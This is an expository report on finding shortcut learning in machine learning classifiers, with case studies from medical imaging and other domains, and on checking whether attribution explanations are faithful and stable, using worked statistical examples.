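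Stating the suspicion matters because a heat map shows only where the model is sensitive. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that such a map is a measurement and not yet an explanation, and that researchers rarely test the explanations they draw from one. A reviewer can easily check the prediction that adding the word PORTABLE to the corner will raise the pneumonia score, whereas the claim that the classifier looks at the corner is hard to refute. A reviewer can only suspect features she recognises, so this step can miss others.

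An edit can mislead in two ways. If a classifier predicts pneumonia whenever an image has either a printed label or a black border, removing the label from an image that has both won't change the output, so the classifier will seem not to use the label. An edit may also make the image unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. Random edits of the same size are a partial check on this.

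To put a number on the result, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score". If $s(x)$ is the input $x$ with the suspected feature added, and $j$ is the class that the feature accompanies in the training data, the score is

$$P\bigl(f(s(x))=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

Suppose a classifier calls 400 unlabelled X-rays healthy, and adding the label changes 340 of these predictions to pneumonia. The score is then 0.85. This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the label, but it does not measure lost accuracy, which depends on how often the label is misleading in practice.

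The classifier might be right on 94% of images at its own hospital and 80% at another that prints no labels. The label may explain only part of that 14-point drop, because the hospitals probably differ in other ways. If covering the labels at the first hospital reduces accuracy to 85%, the label explains roughly 9 of the points, and something else explains the other 5. Testing on data from another hospital can also miss a shortcut altogether if those data contain it too.

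### A planted fault and an unplanted one

The best-known demonstration of this kind is probably the wolf and husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

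The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. The students then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

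| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. The two mistakes were also a strong clue, and nearly half the students had mentioned snow before seeing any explanation. The result shows that LIME's explanations can help people recognise a fault that the experimenters already knew about.

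Because of this fault, the classifier has no robustness to a change of background, and its reliability equals the share of photographs in which the background matches the animal. That share was 80% in the ten pictures, but it could be almost anything in another set.

The same paper's discussion-group classifier is better evidence, because nobody planted its dependence on message headers. To measure the damage, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They compared the original classifier with one trained after they had removed many of the words that would not carry over:

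| | Held-out messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the worse classifier for web pages. People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, were good at identifying the better one from explanations of a few predictions, and they did better when submodular pick had chosen the examples. In a further experiment, similar recruits marked words they thought the classifier should not use, and classifiers retrained without those words were more accurate on the web pages. There were three rounds with new people in each, and a round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed just under 11 minutes of work.

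The explanations showed a fault that the test score did not. The fault was mainly a lack of robustness to a change of source, since the original classifier was very reliable on messages with the familiar headers. The cleaned classifier still lost almost 20 points on the web pages, so removing the obvious shortcuts did not remove every difference between the sources.

### A true pattern that gives bad advice

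A shortcut can be less arbitrary than a message header. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in the United States that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

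Patients with asthma did die at a lower rate than the general population, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment was very effective. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their death rate.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one data set, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team still chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight. They could have corrected the asthma pattern in the networks too, but they had no way to find out what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

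Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate type of readable model, which adds up one curve for each feature and a small number of terms for pairs of features. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.846 for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. They thought these two patterns might have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

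Researchers first discovered the asthma rule by reading a model, not by applying an explanation method to an opaque one. By 2015 the rule was a known fault, which the 2015 model illustrated. The patterns for lung disease and chest pain were newly suspected faults that still needed investigation.

An ordinary test would not have caught the fault, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Collecting data without the shortcut would have been unethical, because it would have meant denying patients that care. The last step of the procedure was therefore impossible, and medical knowledge had to replace it.

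Whether the model is reliable depends on what people use it for. In later slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for health insurers, who want to know how many patients die under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. In this report's terms, the model is not robust to a change in treatment. An insurer would not cause that change, but a hospital following the model's advice would, and the model's predictions for asthma patients would then become unreliable as well.

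Editing the model also requires care. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 25% would die at home, and about 11% of all patients die. Setting the asthma term to zero would raise an otherwise average asthma patient's predicted risk from 5% to about 11%, still far below the 25% risk at home. Caruana and colleagues mention that an expert could instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the expert could not determine from the data how large the increase should be.

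### Source tags and image borders

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give a clearer example of using explanations to find something unexpected. They examined two image classifiers, an older type based on Fisher vectors and a deep neural network, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy.

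Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards until every pixel $p$ has a score $R_p$. The scores add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

For pictures of horses, the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about one fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the older classifier's "horse" prediction weakened greatly and the network's stayed almost unchanged. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

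Reading heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heat map for every image of a class and clusters the maps by similarity. A person then judges whether each cluster represents a sensible strategy. For the horse pictures, SpRAy produced four clusters: horses with riders, source tags in upright pictures, source tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

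SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that the team had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures. Aeroplane pictures mostly have plain blue sky at their borders, which made their padding distinctive, and the network had learned to use it. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

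Editing confirmed that both faults were real. They concern robustness much more than reliability on familiar photographs, where the tags and the padding did predict the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the older classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. That may be too strong, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and the classifier must have used something else for at least some of them. Measuring its accuracy on untagged pictures would show how many horses it misses without the tag.

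They also give the example of a neural network that learned to score without limit in a computer pinball game by nudging the table. Its heat maps showed that it ignored the flippers. The network is reliable in that version of the game because the strategy works perfectly there, but the strategy would stop working if an update penalised nudging.

### Covid-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models the same way to find out what such models learn. According to the Allen School (2021), their computer science school at the University of Washington, they suspected before computing any heat maps that the shortage of data on a new disease would lead models to learn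 which data set an image came from.

The first training set combined 408 Covid-positive images, mostly cropped from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of a printed letter, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In the second set, the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from only one, though the set seemed safer because all its images came from one region of Spain.

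Models trained on the first set did very well on held-out images from the same sources. These models lost half of their predictive performance, presumably meaning half of their margin over guessing, when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the second set. Models trained on the second set did just as badly when tested on the first, which surprised the researchers. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did models tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. This made it less likely that overcomplicated models or inconsistent labels caused the drop.

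Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, image edges and the patient's shoulders. The team also trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

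They then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of Covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

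The explanations turned an existing, general suspicion about the data into a list of particular features that the team could test. The fault was partly a lack of robustness, since performance fell when the hospital changed. It also made the high internal score a poor estimate of reliability at any real hospital, because no hospital gets its positive cases from publications and its negative cases from somewhere else.

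DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model may do fairly well in an external test, on data from a new hospital, without detecting the disease. Models could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets, and the difference in shoulder position also appeared in both, so a model that uses these features may still do fairly well on new data. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of Covid-19. This is plausible, though showing that a model could learn a patient's sex does not show that their classifiers used it.

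### Shortcuts that the reviewer does not suspect

In these cases the researchers knew about the fault, suspected something like it, or recognised it on sight. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations also help someone who does not know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in three image tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and recognising dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class.

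For each task they trained "shortcut models", with a spurious score above 0.85, and "normal models", with scores below 0.1 for every planted feature. They could therefore be sure which models were faulty. They applied four gradient-based attribution methods and compared the resulting heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. On this scale, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four methods on the hand X-rays:

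| Comparison of heat maps | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on images with the shortcut, against an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, on images without the shortcut | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, on images with the shortcut | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The first row shows that the methods located the tag fairly well but hardly located the blur at all. A tag is a small object in one place, so a heat map can highlight it and a reviewer can interpret the result. Blur is a property of the whole background. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, and a reviewer would have to work out whether the model was responding to its sharpness, its brightness or something in it. LIME had much the same difficulty with the sepia photographs. Blurring also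 removes edges, which gradient maps often respond to, and this may have lowered the scores further.

The size of the difference is less certain than the table suggests. An appendix gives another set of figures for the blurred hand X-rays, ranging from 0.49 to 0.92, apparently for the same comparison with an ideal map, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. But a different kind of explanation also failed to detect the blur. It measures how sensitive a model's predictions of a class are to a concept that the user defines with example images, and it did detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them.

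The heat maps also often highlighted the tag in normal models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map of a normal model was slightly closer to the ideal "tag only" map (0.76) than the map of a model that depended on the tag (0.71). A bright spot on a tag is therefore a reason to test the model by editing the tag, but not evidence that the model uses it.

The second row of the table is meant to represent a reviewer who doesn't know about the shortcut and sees only images without it. If the shortcut model's maps look like those of a normal model, nothing in them will alert her to the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail this test, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which counts as weak similarity on the paper's own scale. The shortcut may have caused the maps to differ, or any two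 separately trained models might differ that much. Comparing two normal models would have helped to settle this. In practice, though, a reviewer usually has no normal model for comparison, so she would have to notice something odd in one model's maps alone.

The test also gives the reviewer no knowledge of the shortcut and no image that contains it. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not know about the source tags either, but the tags were in the pictures they examined. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Explanations can reveal a visible shortcut that nobody suspected if the reviewer examines cases where it is present, which is a good reason to explain many predictions from every class.

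Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and some were told beforehand about possible shortcuts. Participants who weren't told gave a model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. Among those who were told, only the concept-based explanations lowered the median to 2, which counts as rejecting the model.

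They conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had not been warned. That is right if an effective method must lead people to reject the faulty model. But two of the methods, heat maps and concepts, lowered the rating of shortcut models by a point and left that of normal models at 4, so these participants may have noticed something. The third method, which shows the training examples that most influenced a prediction, lowered both ratings to 3, so it did not help people tell the models apart.

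*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, but its method allows different types of explanation to be compared fairly. Even if the two models' explanations differ measurably, a reviewer with only one model still has to recognise the problem.

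### Recent work on detection

The blurred background was artificial, but real data sets contain similar shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for them in the data instead of the model. It uses a detector for one named property, such as sharpness, and checks whether the detector's output separates Covid-positive from negative X-rays. If the AUC differs clearly from 0.5, a model trained on those images could use that property as a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection compiled by computer scientists, and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method avoids having to recognise blur in a heat map, but someone still has to name each property in advance, and a given model may not use a shortcut that exists in its training data.

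People may be unable to see some shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that neural networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts cannot perceive it. If race is also related to the diagnosis in the training data, a classifier could use it without a radiologist recognising any sign of this. One can still test for this by comparing the model's errors between groups of patients, if the hospital has recorded each patient's race. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also uses known attributes to study how a trained model's dependence on shortcuts varies from image to image.

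Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several ways of correcting image classifiers under realistic conditions, with little data and with the misleading combination of shortcut and class in nearly every training image. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one generates altered images that change the model's answer and adds them to the training data with appropriate labels, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

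Delzer and Bender's results for detection were less encouraging. Most of the correction methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. They tried each of these methods once with the true labels and once with groups found by SpRAy, because the only other broadly suitable option they knew of was labelling by hand. SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

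The shortage of such images also makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Suppose only 1% of a hospital's pneumonia images lack a printed label. A validation set with 200 pneumonia images would contain about two of them, so the measured accuracy on them would probably be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that this problem made choosing between models and adjusting their settings unreliable. The hospital would do better to collect more images without a printed label, or to cover the label on existing ones, before comparing methods.

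Another line of work looks for shortcuts inside the model. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have documented shortcut learning in medical AI mainly by studying models' behaviour, without identifying the mechanism. The paper aims to find which attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of an image, carry a shortcut based on annotations in chest X-rays. If this method proves reliable, it could show whether a correction has removed a model's dependence on the shortcut or only hidden it on the cases tested.

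People can currently test for a visible shortcut quite well once they have named it, because editing the feature shows directly whether the model depends on it. Finding a visible shortcut that nobody has named is much less dependable, and works best when many images share it and a reviewer examines some of them. Heat maps are of little use for shortcuts that people cannot see, and it is better to test named properties of the data or compare errors between recorded groups. A developer who reports finding no shortcuts should therefore list the ones tested for, such as printed markers, borders, sharpness and patient position, so that a buyer can see what was not tested.

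## Checking the explanation before relying on it

A search for shortcuts usually starts from an explanation, and a bad explanation can send it in the wrong direction, as when heat maps highlighted a hospital tag in models that ignored it. An explanation is the output of a separate calculation, with its own approximations and sometimes its own random choices. A reviewer therefore has three things to check:

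- Faithfulness: whether the explanation matches what the model computed.
- Explanation stability: whether she would get much the same explanation if she ran the method again, or changed the input or the training run slightly.
- Model stability: whether the model's predictions, and the features they depend on, stay the same after retraining.

Whether an explanation is stable and whether it is faithful to the model are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A program that ignores the model and traces the outlines of objects in a picture gives the same map every time, so its maps are perfectly stable but not at all faithful. If retraining changes which features a model depends on, a faithful explanation has to change too.

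### Testing for faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about systems that process language, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the way the model reached its decision, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. For example, a program trained on explanations that people wrote will probably produce explanations that sound reasonable, but they may not be faithful. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that a language model writes out with its answer. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because she will believe that she knows the model's reasons.

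The paper therefore advises against asking people whether an explanation looks right. It also warns that an explanation can help people without being faithful. In its example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model made its decisions.

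A better test is to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. In an erasure test, the reviewer removes the features with the highest scores and observes the output. If $x_{-k}$ is the input without its top $k$ features and $x_k$ is the input with only those features, two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{-k}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_k)$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence falls to 30% without the three words the explanation ranks highest, and to 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05, and both support the explanation.

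Erasure tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which is often false. The classifier that reported pneumonia if it found either a printed label or a black border would still report it after the label was erased from an image with both. The test could therefore count against an explanation that correctly listed the label.

An explainer fails some other tests if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. These tests depend on the assumption that such models reason in the same way. But the two pneumonia models agreed on every image in their hospital's data while giving different weights to a cloudy lung patch and a ward label, and a faithful explainer should still have distinguished them. Such a test is fair only if the models also agree on images that have the patch or the label but not both.

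### Finding out why an explanation changed

An explanation may change because of sampling noise in the explainer, because two features are correlated, or because the model itself has changed. A reviewer can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time:

1. Keep the model and the input fixed, and run the explainer many times with different random seeds. Any variation must come from the explainer.
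2. Increase the number of samples until this variation is small. It should fall with the square root of the number, so 100 times as many samples should reduce it to about a tenth.
3. Retrain the model several times and explain the same input under each version, using the larger number of samples. Any variation beyond the remaining noise comes from differences between the versions.
4. Add together the scores of features that nearly always occur together. If the sum is stable but its division between the features varies, correlation is probably involved.
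5. Edit one of those features in real inputs and run every version on the results. If the versions respond differently, they really depend on different features. If they respond alike, the explainer has probably divided the credit arbitrarily.

The first three steps split the variance of a feature's score $\phi_i$ into two parts, where $m$ is the version of the model and $s$ is the explainer's seed:

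$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i)=E_m\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_s(\phi_i\mid m)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}_m\bigl(E_s[\phi_i\mid m]\bigr)$$

The first part is noise from the explainer, and the second is the difference between versions.

Suppose a hospital trains five versions of a pneumonia classifier and explains each version's prediction for the same image of an ill patient. With enough samples, rerunning the explainer changes a score by only about 0.01.

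| Version | Score of the lung patch | Score of the ward label | Sum | Fall in pneumonia score when the label is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The label's score has a standard deviation of about 0.25 across the versions, far more than the noise. The two features' scores have a constant sum, so when one is higher, the other is lower. The last column shows that the versions really do differ in how much they rely on the label, because covering it changes each version's output in line with its label score. If covering the label had reduced the pneumonia score by 0.5 in every version, the differences in the label's score would have come from the explainer. The versions differ because the correlation in the training data allowed each one to learn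 a different mixture of the two features.

Telling noise in the explainer apart from a real difference between versions of the model matters for reliability, because only a real difference is a warning that some versions may fail at a hospital without ward labels.

### Randomising the model's weights

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea.

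The first test replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. It did this in 17 stages on a network that recognises objects in photographs, and also covered smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It compared each new heat map with the original, using rank correlation between the pixels and measures of visual similarity.

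In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the smaller networks until their outputs matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Its heat maps should therefore differ from those of a properly trained network.

The tests included some methods that are variations on the plain input gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $r$, usually a blank one, and moves to the real image in $m$ small steps. For each pixel $i$, it averages the gradient $g_i$ over these steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline:

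$$(x_i-r_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i\Bigl(r+\frac{k}{m}(x-r)\Bigr)$$

Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, which tends to give sharper pictures.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Input gradients, Grad-CAM | The maps changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The maps still looked similar, but the signed scores soon had almost no rank correlation with the originals |
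| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The maps hardly changed |

The middle row shows why looking at the maps is not enough. In an image of a digit, the background pixels are 0, so multiplying them by any gradient gives 0, and the digit's shape remains visible even if the gradients are random. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still highlighted plausible parts of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

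A later paper, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), agrees that methods that don't modify the gradients react to randomised weights. It also suggests that some of its measurements depend on how the random weights are chosen.

The tests can rule out a method for some purposes but cannot show that it is faithful. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator, and then produced a map of random noise, would pass the first test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies this test to a newer kind of image model, finds that the maps change a lot, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the change shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

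### Planting known faults

Another approach is to give a model a known fault and check whether an explanation reveals it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) did this with four kinds of fault and a large set of attribution methods.

The first fault was reliance on the background. A classifier was trained to distinguish birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal in them, it predicted the animal associated with the background 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

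| Planted fault | What the attribution maps showed |
|---|---|
| The background predicts the class | Most methods highlighted the background |
| 10% of the training labels are wrong | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as maps from a model trained with the right label |
| Random weights replace the trained ones | Guided backpropagation and several related methods did not react to changes in the higher layers |
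| The images are of a kind the model was not trained on | Maps often looked similar to those of a suitable model, but ranked the pixels very differently |

The first result does not hold equally for all 15 methods. Thirteen produced maps with a visual similarity between 0.44 and 0.70 to an ideal map that highlighted only the background, while the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second target, and the same two scored highest. But Adebayo and colleagues built the second target partly from each method's own map of the empty background, so a method that produces nearly blank maps would probably match it whether or not the method had found the fault.

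The fourth result is another reason to be cautious about judging maps by eye. For pictures of clothing, the gradient maps of a clothing classifier and a digit classifier had a visual similarity of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixels was about 0.001. In an accompanying study with 54 people, participants mostly used wrong predictions rather than the maps to identify faulty models.

Some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation were among the methods that did not react to the higher layers. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this family of methods to find the source tags in horse pictures. Their conclusion about the tags is still sound because they confirmed it by cutting a tag out and pasting it into another picture.

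A planted fault has a big advantage over an erasure test because the tester knows the right answer, but it is hard to make the fault realistic. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) notes that a planted feature must be easy enough to learn that the tester can verify the model uses it, but should also look natural in the data. A bamboo forest behind every dog is very easy to learn, so detecting it is weak evidence that a method would find a subtle fault. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a planted shortcut to check whether the methods that score best on its faithfulness tests are also the ones that reveal the shortcut.

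### Shifting the input

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* also describes two tests that change the input instead of the model. Kindermans and colleagues proposed adding a constant to every input and checking whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same.

A change in the network's first layer can cancel the shift exactly. If that layer computes $w\cdot x+b$, a second network can take inputs shifted by $c$ and subtract $w\cdot c$ from its constant term:

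$$w\cdot(x+c)+(b-w\cdot c)=w\cdot x+b$$

The two networks then give the same output for every picture and have the same gradients. But gradient × input changes, because each pixel's score goes from $x_i g_i$ to $(x_i+c_i)g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient. For instance, if one program stores black as 0 and white as 1, every black pixel gets a score of zero. If another stores black as −1 and white as 0, every white pixel gets a score of zero instead, although the pictures and the predictions are the same.

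Integrated gradients has the same problem if the baseline stays at 0, but not if the baseline moves with the data. The test therefore shows that these methods depend on a reference point, more than it shows a general fault in them. A reviewer who uses one of them should state that reference point, such as a black image or the average patient.

The second test uses small changes to a single input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) with the general principle that an explanation should not vary under small perturbations of the input. The usual way to measure this is by the largest change in the explanation $E$ relative to the change in the input, over all inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$:

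$$L(x)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|E(x')-E(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

A low $L$ means that similar inputs get similar explanations. The search for the maximum ratio may miss it, so the measured value may be too low. Noise can make the measured value too high. If rerunning an explainer on one input changes the explanation by 0.05, comparing that input with one 0.001 away gives a ratio of about 50, even if the model treats both identically. The reviewer should therefore reduce the sampling noise before measuring $L$.

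Correct explanations can also produce a high value. A lender's model might score applicants who earn less than £40,000 by their missed payments and everyone else by their debts. Two applicants who earn £39,900 and £40,100 could both get a 70% chance of approval for different reasons. An explainer that gave similar explanations for both would be more stable but less faithful. The test wrongly assumes that this model uses similar information whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs.

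People can also deceive explainers on purpose, so all these checks are weaker evidence when whoever supplies the model has something to hide.

### Comparing lists of features

Reviewers often look only at the few features with the highest scores, so it is useful to measure how far two such lists agree. Suppose that a lender runs an explainer twice on the same model and the same applicant:

| Rank | First run | Second run |
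|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments | Missed payments |
| 2 | Income | Debt |
| 3 | Debt | Income |
| 4 | Postcode | Age of account |
| 5 | Time in job | Number of cards |

The Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The lists share three features and contain seven distinct features in all, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

The Jaccard overlap ignores the order of the features. Average overlap takes it into account by comparing the top feature of each list, then the top two, and so on. If $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the first $d$ features of the two lists,

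$$AO=\frac1k\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

For the lender's lists, the average overlap is the mean of 1, 0.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.6, or 0.77. If the shared features had been in the last three places instead, in the same order, the average overlap would have been 0.29, but the Jaccard overlap would still have been 3/7.

Either number is more impressive when the total number of features is larger. Two random lists of five features share at least three half the time if the model uses only ten features, but less than once in a thousand times if it uses 100.

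The model and the applicant were the same in both runs, so the differences must be noise from the explainer, and they are not evidence that the model is unstable. The first run alone is also not enough to conclude that postcode is among the five most important features.

More runs would help. If missed payments, income and debt appear in the top five in all 20 runs, the lender can be 95% confident that any one of them would appear in at least 86% of further runs. If postcode appears in 11 of the 20, its score is probably so close to the cut-off for fifth place that a little noise puts it on either side. Appearing in about half the runs doesn't mean that the model uses postcode about half the time. A lender worried about postcodes needs to know the size of the score, not its rank.

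### Putting intervals around the scores

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate this kind of noise without repeated runs. They treat LIME's linear fit as a statistical estimate, and do the same for a common version of SHAP that also uses one. For an altered copy $z$ with output $y$, they write

$$y=\phi^{\top}z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

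where $\phi$ is the list of scores and $\pi_x(z)$ is again the closeness of the copy to the original. From the sampled outputs, the method calculates a credible interval for each score, which is a range that contains the score with a stated probability, such as 95%. The centre of the interval is the score that LIME or SHAP would have given.

One example is a prediction from COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. With 100 altered copies, the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000, the intervals were narrow enough to show that the most important feature was whether the defendant was female. Ordinary LIME gave contradictory scores for the two sample sizes and did not indicate that the first set was unreliable.

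The method also estimates how many more copies a reviewer needs. After $S$ copies, with an average squared error of $s^2$ and an average closeness of $\bar\pi$, the number still required is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2}-S$$

where $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but their derivation makes it the distance from the centre to either end. Suppose that $s^2$ is 0.02, $\bar\pi$ is 0.5 and the lender has used 100 copies. To know a score to within 0.05, it needs about 146 more. To know it to within 0.01, it needs about 6,050 more, because a margin one fifth as large takes 25 times as many copies in total.

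If the postcode's score is then 0.04, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.05, the lender can conclude that the score is small but probably not zero. If the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.14, the lender can't tell whether the score is small or whether it differs from zero, and should take more samples before drawing any conclusion about postcodes.

Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP. Their method can also choose the altered copies of the input whose outputs are hardest to predict, which made the process up to twice as fast as random sampling.

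An explanation can have a narrow interval and still be unfaithful. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Its output depends entirely on these features, but if all the altered copies count equally, the best linear model gives both a score of zero. With enough samples, the interval around these misleading scores becomes very narrow. Slack and colleagues therefore also estimate the error term $\epsilon$, which measures how badly the linear model fits and does not disappear with more samples. A reviewer should look at both the interval and the error term, though neither shows what would happen if the developer retrained the model.

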